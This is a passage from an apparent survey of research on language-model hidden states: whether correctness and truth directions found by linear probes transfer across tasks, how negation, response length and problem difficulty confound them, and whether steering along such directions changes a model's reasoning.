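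Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe differently on states from the same layers, and it gave lower scores to solutions ruined by one step than to those that could still be rescued. The states therefore contain information that the usual correctness probe doesn't use. However, no single probe was better at finding the exact failing step than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step was less accurate than this rule in all ten runs.

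### Which earlier results are exposed

The earlier positive results differ in how much of each confound their designs leave in place:

| Result | Response length | Problem difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Embedding | No token-count baseline in the original tests | Exposed, with one response per question |
| Latent-Trajectory AUROCs | Exposed through the formulas | Exposed, because most pairs are between problems |
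| Latent-Trajectory choice among attempts stopped at 2,000 tokens | Equal length so far | Controlled |
| StALT | Partly controlled | Exposed |
| Late-step classifier (Sun and colleagues) | Exposed through the number of steps | Exposed, but unlikely to explain the late rise |
| First-fifth classifier (Masoomi and colleagues) | Exposed through average velocity | Strongly exposed, with half the problems easy and half hard |
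| Logic-puzzle pairs (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*) | Equal length so far | Controlled |

The late-step classifier is a partial exception because its AUROC was much higher near the answer than at the first steps. Information about the question is available from the start, and Bulut found, as did He and colleagues, that the influence of this information seems to fade as the model writes. Difficulty could therefore account for much of the early AUROC, but it is a poor explanation for the increase.

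Stopping attempts at the same point controls only for the length so far. A hidden state after 48 or 2,000 tokens may already indicate whether the model is about to answer or will continue for thousands of tokens, and the logic-puzzle probe mostly detected early answers. Researchers could control for both length and difficulty over whole solutions by comparing correct and incorrect attempts of similar length at the same problem. The public dataset that Bulut used has 256 attempts per problem and more than 2,000 failures among the 22 mixed problems, so it may be large enough to supply such pairs.

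## Whether correct-minus-incorrect directions transfer to other tasks

Within one benchmark, words, length and difficulty can all help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A stricter test is to compute a direction from one task and apply it to another task with different vocabulary. If the direction still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, the words of the first task can't be the reason.

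### Computing the direction

For correct and incorrect answers to one task, the difference in means at a chosen layer and the score of a new answer are:

d = (mean of correct answers) − (mean of incorrect answers)

score = d · x

Here x is the hidden state of the new answer. Most of these studies take one hidden state per answer, at its last token, so they average over answers rather than over the tokens within an answer.

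Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced this as mass-mean probing and applied it to true and false statements. They argued that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, can tilt away from the direction of truth because tilting reduces interference from other features. When scoring new examples from the same dataset, they multiplied d by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to axes along which the examples vary a lot for reasons other than truth. If d is (1, 1) and the variances along the two axes are 9 and 1, the corrected direction is (1/9, 1). For other datasets, where the variances may differ, they used d without this correction.

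How well a direction identifies correct answers depends on what is subtracted from the correct-answer state. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also tried subtracting the state for the question without an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, this direction picked the right option 27.6% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, barely above chance, because it mainly captured the presence of an answer. Subtracting the average state for the wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 66.5%.

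### Why a correctness direction might transfer

Call the directions for two tasks d(A) and d(B). If we score task B's answers with d(A), the average score of the correct answers exceeds that of the incorrect ones by

d(A) · d(B) = ‖d(A)‖ · ‖d(B)‖ · (cosine similarity)

If the two tasks' directions consist mostly of one shared correctness component, the cosine between them is high and the direction transfers. If the cosine is zero, correct and incorrect answers have the same average score, and if it is negative, incorrect answers score higher on average.

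If the directions from tasks A and B have a low positive cosine, A's direction still transfers to B, but less well. If B's own direction separates correct and incorrect answers by two standard deviations, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread along both directions, the AUROC on B is 0.92 with B's own direction, 0.76 with A's direction at a cosine of 0.5, and 0.60 at a cosine of 0.17.

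*SelectTTRL* (2026) assumes, but does not show, that every task shares a correctness direction u. Under this assumption, it derives that v · Σu must be positive for an extracted direction v to work on a new task, where Σ is the covariance of the new task's hidden states. Because hidden states in practice vary more in some directions than in others, transfer depends on this covariance as well as on the angle between v and u.

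Models may also not represent correctness in general. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model's hidden states must encode a refusal because refusing is the model's own decision, while correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world. A model with a false belief may therefore have no internal sign that the belief is false. In the paper's tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over prompt features, which was within the noise.

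### Truth across different vocabularies

The best evidence for transfer comes from simple factual statements. Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and recorded the hidden state at the closing punctuation. In the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

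Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked whether wording could explain such results. For each dataset, Garg trained text-only classifiers on short sequences of characters and words, and called their accuracy the floor. The floor was near chance within most datasets, which makes sense for the city statements because their truth depends on which city is paired with which country. For the number comparisons it was 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's accuracy when trained and tested on them is weak evidence that it detects more than wording.

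Across datasets, the floor drops to chance:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

These results are strong evidence against a purely lexical account of truth directions. A probe that had learned only which number words go with true comparisons would have had no basis for classifying statements about Spanish vocabulary.

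Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting probable text, since true statements are often more predictable. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where improbable statements tend to be true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but the model expects "France" as the last word. The truth probes must therefore use something besides probability.

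All of this evidence concerns short statements that a model reads. It shows that a difference in means can capture more than the words used, but not that this holds for reasoning the model writes.

### Negation and depth

A truth direction computed from affirmative statements can rank negated statements backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on versions with "not", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

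Poulis and colleagues attribute this to sentence polarity, whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Polarity alone can't explain how the early probes separate true from false affirmative statements so well, since all of those statements have the same polarity. Marks and Tegmark's explanation fits better. They suggest that the early signal may be close association, such as the link between Paris and France, which goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

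A toy example shows what happens as truth becomes more prominent than association. The first entry of each direction is truth and the second is association:

| Stage | Affirmative direction | Negated direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association dominates | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Equal strength | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Truth dominates | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |

Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for city statements and their negations were first opposite, then at right angles, then aligned across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. Measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this pattern. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and a general direction, which doesn't reverse, explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained the larger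 share.

In the middle row, the two directions have a cosine of zero even though both contain the same truth component, so a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared component. Adding the directions gives (4, 0), which has only the truth component. This may be why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalized better after training on statements together with their opposites.

Probes detect arithmetic truth in later layers than factual truth. At layer 12, a probe for single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 on its own task. At layer 25, the arithmetic probe also transferred to factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The directions of the factual probes became stable in the later layers, while those of the arithmetic and counting probes converged less.

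Probes transferred poorly to statements that took several intermediate results to check. One task used statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on that task reached 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on it. Arithmetic probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. The models had to evaluate each statement without writing out any steps, so the limit may be what they can compute in one pass. The harder statements were also longer. Still, the truth directions are least reliable on the statements closest to multi-step reasoning.

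### Directions for correct answers

Judging a model's own answers is closer to judging its reasoning, but probes trained to do this transfer much less consistently across tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to seven question sets. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but didn't transfer well between those sets and the ones on biology or mathematics.

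Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while two of the factual sets exceeded 0.7. Cosine correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Other factors may therefore have contributed to the failures, which Azizian and colleagues attribute to the low cosines.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes across all 600 ordered pairs of 25 tasks, on two models, and also found better transfer between tasks of the same reasoning type. None of 100,000 random reassignments of the types produced as large a difference. Tasks of one type may also share wording or format, so the type of reasoning may not be the reason for the better transfer.

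Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied factual and hallucinated versions of given texts with three models and three datasets. Within a dataset, the difference in means alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834, although it accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. A probe using all dimensions reached 0.952. The directions for different datasets were nearly orthogonal, and the cosine between two directions had a correlation of 0.86 with transfer between their datasets, though over only six pairs.

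Lee and colleagues also report that removing the difference in means lowered detection to 0.499, and conclude that the direction is necessary. As with Sahoo and colleagues' regression, this result was nearly inevitable, because a linear probe depends on differences between group averages. Detection would fall in the same way if the difference in means came entirely from word choice.

### A result that changed on revision

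In the first version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues reported large accuracy gains and nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks. They used 50 labelled questions per task and five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, choosing answers with the direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's log-probabilities. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the gain was 38 to 52 points. The cosines between the directions for ARC, school biology and TruthfulQA were mostly below 0.17.

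The revised version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, covers 12 models and concludes "Mostly Not". The conclusion changed because of the baseline. The original comparison used cloze scoring, which measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. The direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of 36 tests on knowledge benchmarks. But the best version of another baseline, which lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters, beat the direction in all 36. The direction carries information about correctness, but less than the model's output already provides.

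*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Adding hidden states to a set of output-based signals raised the AUROC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The identifier alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 on that task with Qwen, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing identifiers.

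The claim of orthogonality is also narrower in the revised paper, where the directions for knowledge benchmarks agree with one another and only TruthfulQA's is nearly orthogonal to the rest. Sampling noise may have lowered some of the original cosines. According to the first version, the directions for school subjects were noisy because each subject had only 10 to 30 validation questions. If the noise in each estimate is as large as the true direction, two estimates of the same direction will have a cosine of only about 0.5.

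The direction for TruthfulQA seems to depend heavily on the answers, since a direction computed without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy. The correct answers must therefore be recognizable without the questions, perhaps from their wording or because they are true statements on their own. This weakens the first version's proposal that models have a separate internal sense of "calibrated truthfulness".

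### Several signals or none

Failed transfer rules out the strong hypothesis that a single correctness component dominates the difference in means on every task. If one did, the directions from different tasks would be closely aligned, and each would work on every task.

Failure to transfer doesn't show that a correct-minus-incorrect direction is lexical. A direction that tracked the vocabulary of wrong answers in biology would fail on mathematics, but so would one that tracked whether the model had recalled the right fact, because solving an equation depends on other things. A direction that tracked difficulty could also fail if the model represents hard biology questions and hard equations differently. Success on a task with different words is therefore more informative than failure.

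Two tasks' directions can share a useful component even when their cosine is low, because larger, task-specific components can hide it. In the first version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the ARC direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B had a cosine below 0.16 with the biology direction, yet it raised accuracy on biology by 20 points over cloze scoring. The biology direction gave no gain.

A single probe can work on many tasks even if the tasks don't share a signal. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven question sets together, and it performed only slightly worse than separate probes for each set. Adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. If one task's direction is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), their sum (1, 1) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones on both tasks, although the two signals are unrelated. Leaving the target task out of training is a better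 test of whether tasks share a signal. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially, and no weighted combination of the other six directions fully recovered the missing one.

Cosines are even less informative about steering. Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states to change the model's behavior. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a given task. After controlling for the task, the cosine between vectors from different prompt templates explained at most 1.1 additional percentage points of the variation in transfer.

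### Reading correctness at the ends of sentences

The choice of token also affects how much a direction can detect. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* trained linear probes to predict, partway through a chain of thought, whether it would reach the correct answer. Accuracy was about 55% when the researchers cut the text at arbitrary tokens, but exceeded 69% for several attention heads (the parallel units within an attention module) when they cut it only at the ends of sentences. Both versions used the state at the last token before the cut, so the gain came from the choice of token, not from averaging over the sentence.

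The paper suggests that truth is a property of complete units of meaning. A simpler explanation is that sentences end in similar punctuation, so the identity of the current word adds less noise. Marks and Tegmark saw this kind of noise when they used the last word of a statement instead of its punctuation. Statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

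Accuracy rose to about 78% when the researchers grouped the sentence-end states by similarity and trained a separate probe for each group. They took this as evidence that each type of reasoning needs its own direction. If they are right, correctness directions can differ within a single solution as well as between tasks. But the groups might also reflect topic or difficulty, and separate probes can fit the data more flexibly than a single probe can.

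### When training rotates the direction

A direction can also stop matching its original task when the model changes. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on grade-school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The comparison used the direction between reasoning and factual-recall questions, so it did not test correct against incorrect answers.

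The difference in means separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00 both before and after training. But the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 near the middle of the model. The hidden states for the same questions also moved, barely in the first layer but by about 61 degrees on average in the last.

The two findings are compatible because Nabi recomputed the direction after training. Suppose the groups' means start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and training moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The means are still as far apart, and a new direction separates the groups perfectly, but both groups average zero along the old direction. After a partial rotation, the old direction could still separate the groups if they were far enough apart. Nabi doesn't report how well the old direction separates the trained model's states.

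The training method in *Reasoning or Memorization?* keeps its direction fixed. If the direction that separates correct from incorrect responses rotates during training, the reward could gradually stop measuring what it measured at the start, even if the hidden states still fully separate the two groups. Recomputing the direction during training would address the rotation, but the new direction, like the old one, could separate the groups by vocabulary.

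## Whether moving the mean changes the reasoning

A direction in a model's hidden states can separate correct answers from incorrect ones without influencing them. To test for influence, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its answers change. One such experiment raised a model's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, while others had no useful effect.

### Ways to move a hidden state

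Additive steering adds a multiple of a direction d to a hidden state h:

new state = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the state the opposite way. Researchers can also remove whatever part of the state lies along d, once they have scaled d to length one:

new state = h − (d · h) d

With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), adding 2d gives (5, 4), and removing d gives (0, 4).

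Both operations usually change the length of the state as well as its direction. Rotation changes only the direction. Let ẑ and v̂ be the original state z and the target, each scaled to length one, let θ be the angle between them, and let t be the fraction of that angle to cover. Then

new state = ‖z‖ · [sin((1−t)θ) · ẑ + sin(tθ) · v̂] / sin θ

Rotating (10, 0) halfway towards (0, 1) gives about (7.1, 7.1), which still has length 10. Adding (0, 10) instead would give the same direction but increase the length to 14.1. After a full rotation (t = 1), the new state points exactly along the target and keeps only its length from the original.

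### Why steering needs controls

Sahoo and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3-14B from one type of reasoning towards another on questions it had answered incorrectly. Steering corrected 40.0% of the answers, but pushing the hidden states equally far in random directions corrected 31.7%. A strong enough push makes the model answer differently, and on multiple-choice questions some of the new answers will be right by luck.

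Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With only 20 random directions, the chosen one would have had to beat all of them for p to fall below 0.05. The test also used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% amounts to about one question. The result doesn't support the idea that the direction controls the type of reasoning, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Since each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, the direction may not have represented reasoning.

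Random directions are a fairly weak control, because many of them may have little effect on anything the model does. A stricter control is the mean of failed states from the same response, which shares the topic and format but not the outcome. Researchers also need to check whether steering changes the style or length of the output. If it makes a model write out its working, or finish before a token limit, accuracy can rise even if the direction doesn't represent sound reasoning.

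### Steering with a question's own chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes the failed-state control. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B the questions from 25 tasks, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for only the answer (the direct prompt).

The researchers recorded the hidden state of every token in the chain of thought at a late layer. They then patched each state into the direct prompt, replacing the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and let the model continue. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the states were recovering for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

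For each question, the researchers averaged the recovering states into one mean, c⁺, and the failed states into another, c⁻. The two means were only about 27 degrees apart for Llama and 21 for Qwen, so a direction close to one is also fairly close to the other. To get further from the failed mean, they used the contrastive direction

d = c⁺ − λ · c⁻

with λ between 0 and 1. Suppose c⁺ = (1, 0.25) and c⁻ = (1, −0.25), which are 28 degrees apart. With λ = 0.5, d is (0.5, 0.375), which lies 23 degrees from the recovering mean and 51 from the failed one. The ordinary difference in means, with λ = 1, would lie 76 degrees from the recovering mean. The researchers tried values up to 0.75, and 0.5 worked best.

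They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt all the way to the chosen direction, once, before the model wrote anything. These are the average accuracies and numbers of generated tokens over the 25 tasks:

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Rotated to recovering mean | 80% | 17 | 82% | 18 |
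| Rotated to contrastive direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated to failed mean | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated to task average | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The effect depends much more on direction than on length. When the researchers inserted the contrastive direction at half to four times its normal length, accuracy stayed between 83% and 87%. Accuracy was low with the failed mean, so not every average from the chain of thought works. Position in the chain explains little of the difference between recovering and failed states. A linear probe separated them with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, while control probes that could use only the success rate at each position reached 0.55 and 0.53.

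The last row of the table shows the result of using one direction per task, the average of the contrastive directions for all its questions. This did no better than the direct prompt, even though the researchers tested each average on the same questions they had used to compute it. On Qwen, applying one task's average to another task lowered accuracy in 465 of 600 pairs of tasks. The gains therefore don't come from a single direction for "solving the task".

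### Where the gain comes from

The comparison with chain of thought is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the answer key to build each direction, and ordinary chain of thought had no such help. A typical chain of thought supplied around 200 states, so patching them amounts to about 200 attempts at the question, and the researchers used the key to identify which attempts worked. Averaged over tasks, 96% of questions for Llama and 97% for Qwen had at least one state that led to the correct answer when patched in. Patching in one of those states again would therefore give 96% or 97% accuracy. The contrastive direction keeps most of the advantage of choosing states with the answer key.

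The direction may also contain the answer itself. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "true", and some states in the chain make the model write "true" while others make it write "false". Sorting them by correctness puts the "true" states in the recovering group, so the contrastive direction points towards writing "true". On Boolean Expressions, a task with true-or-false answers, rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 100% with an average output of three tokens. That leaves no room for written reasoning. Rotating to the failed mean gave 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which would make sense if it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. (Some of the failures could also be unreadable answers, which counted as incorrect.)

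One could test this by choosing a wrong answer and rotating the hidden states towards the mean of those that produce it. If the model then gave the wrong answer just as reliably, the direction would be determining the answer rather than improving the reasoning.

Selecting an answer is a less convincing explanation for arithmetic. With the rotation, Llama's accuracy on multistep arithmetic rose from 0.4% to 82%, and it wrote an average of 55 tokens of working. The rotation evidently started a useful calculation. But only two or three layers remained between the rotation and the next token, so it may have mainly affected the first word of the response. In one example, the direct prompt gave the wrong answer 121, while the rotated version began with "add", wrote out 21 + 50 and reached 71. Forcing the same first word without rotation would show how much of the gain comes from the first word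 alone.

The task averages raised accuracy by more than ten points on only two tasks, multistep arithmetic (from 0% to 48% on Llama) and GSM8K (from 9% to 32%). On both tasks, answering without any working nearly always fails. The part of the direction that questions share may therefore do little more than make the model write out steps.

Even a completely successful rotation would not show that natural shifts along the direction measure reasoning quality. On questions that a model had answered incorrectly with both prompts, the contrastive direction produced the correct answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Many chains that ended in a wrong answer therefore contained recovering states, so their presence does not mean the reasoning was sound. The researchers did not test whether chains whose overall mean lies closer to the recovering direction are more often correct.

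The results show that a model can reach a correct answer from a suitably chosen state, but the researchers don't show how to find that state without the answer key. When they trained a regression model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt.

### A difficulty direction with no visible effect

A direction can predict a property without controlling it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* tested this by steering a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model along the probe's difficulty direction while the model worked on programming problems. The experiment used nine strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. For comparison, it also used a random direction of the same size and another at right angles to the difficulty direction.

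Steering along the three directions had no consistent effect on the length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for the difficulty direction, 0.26 to 0.43 for the random direction and 0.32 to 0.49 for the orthogonal direction. However, the test was too noisy to detect a moderate effect. Even at strength zero, where all three conditions use the same unsteered model, the correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32.

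The result for response length is clearer. The average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in every condition. If the direction controlled whether the model treats a problem as easy or hard, pushing it by three standard deviations should have changed the length noticeably.

The researchers also erased the linear difficulty signal from recorded hidden states and recalculated the correlation, which fell only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This test is weaker evidence than steering because they did not rerun the model. Directness also depends on distances across 3,584 dimensions, so removing a few directions will usually have little effect on it, whatever they represent.

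### Medical errors that a probe can detect but steering can't correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a direction that detects reasoning errors can also correct them. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical multiple-choice question ten times. If at least six answers were correct, Liu called the wrong ones "overthinking". The label also requires more than 200 tokens, but over 99% of all wrong responses were that long, so in practice it means an error on a question the model usually gets right.

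A linear probe distinguished these errors from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy at its best layer. Liu drew the correct responses from the same questions as the errors, which limits how much question difficulty could explain the result. The probe was much less accurate at telling overthinking from other errors, scoring 71.6% when always choosing the more common class would score 66.7%.

Liu then added differences in means to the hidden states during new attempts at 1,273 test questions. None of the 29 combinations of layer, strength and type of direction reliably improved accuracy. Steering aimed at the specific type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering along the component shared by all the correct-minus-incorrect directions lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though it pushed the states towards the average correct response.

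The interventions were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely. The same code also successfully steered the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The gap is about twice the standard deviation among the ten random directions, so the model probably uses something along the overthinking direction. Liu suggests that the error signal overlaps with information needed to answer the question, but accepts that the direction could be part of correct reasoning.

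This failure doesn't show that the signal was lexical. A hidden state can reflect an error in the reasoning without causing it, so changing the state may not fix the error. The directions may also have come from the wrong tokens. Liu took most of them from the last token of finished responses but applied them while the model was still writing. Directions from the end of the prompt didn't help either. A single fixed direction may also be too simple. A small nonlinear network, trained on the same kind of examples to adjust the hidden states, corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points.

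Lexical signals can also be effective for steering. In experiments by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, adding "Okay" near the start of Olmo-3-7B's solutions nearly doubled its accuracy. If a direction mainly made a model more likely to write "Okay", steering along it might well improve the answers. Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether a signal is lexical.

### Pushing a model towards reasoning or recall

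Hong and colleagues used their reasoning-against-recall direction to steer the model on many questions. They added it to the hidden states of each question's tokens at one layer, with a positive strength for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions. They chose the strength on separate validation questions. These are the accuracies on reasoning questions before and after steering, in percent:

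| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | Multilingual GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

The gains are largest on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, and average only 1.9 points on GSM8K. Steering in the opposite direction also improves recall, by up to 12.6 points for Gemma on the recall part of MMLU-Pro.

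The best evidence that the direction matters is that moving along it has opposite effects on reasoning and recall. As the strength increased from zero, accuracy rose on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which contains GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details. As the strength fell below zero, accuracy rose on recall questions and dropped more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized some of the original problems and could still answer them by recall. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

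Still, Hong and colleagues report no comparison with random directions with strength tuned in the same way, and no check on response length. Responses were limited to 200 new tokens, so a push towards shorter answers or a more readable format could also have raised the scores. The direction also has a surface feature built in. GPT-4o gave each MMLU-Pro question a reasoning score from 0 to 1, with instructions to add 0.5 if the question contained numerical values, and questions scoring above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

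In a further test, they selected 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose hidden states lay on the "wrong" side of the direction for their label. Steering the hidden states to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only go up from zero, and random directions also corrected many wrong answers in the study by Sahoo and colleagues. This test had no random control, so it is unclear how much of the 21% comes from this particular direction.

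A state further towards reasoning isn't necessarily better. In one of their examples, Llama was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. It incorrectly reasoned that the speed would fall to a quarter. Steering it towards recall produced the correct answer, that the speed stays the same. The direction seems to influence how the model approaches a question, and the better approach depends on the question.

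### Removing or amplifying hidden thoughts

Latent reasoning models do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead of text. They feed a hidden state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, in small models based on GPT-2 in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). Earlier researchers had found patterns in these hidden states that looked like a search through several possible paths or like intermediate results in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models without the feedback step or the special training that supposedly produced them.

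They then removed the thoughts altogether. The graph task asks the model to follow links between concepts, and the arithmetic task is GSM8K:

| Model | Graph task, with → without thoughts | Arithmetic, with → without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |

Coconut clearly depends on its thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task. The version trained in a different order did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so hidden computation can also make answers worse.

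A thought may still affect the model's answer even if the model can do without it. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which small changes to a thought most affected the model's error. On the graph task, removing these directions from Coconut's thoughts left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did. Testing only removal would have suggested that the thoughts had no influence. Removal may have made little difference because the model had another way to reach the same answer.

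Strong amplification has the opposite problem. The researchers scaled the chosen part of each thought by up to 100 times, and they caution that such changes can push a model into states it never normally enters. If an answer changes under those conditions, the direction can affect the output, but its ordinary variation may not. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the chosen ones. However, removing the chosen directions lowered arithmetic accuracy, while removing random ones had almost no effect.
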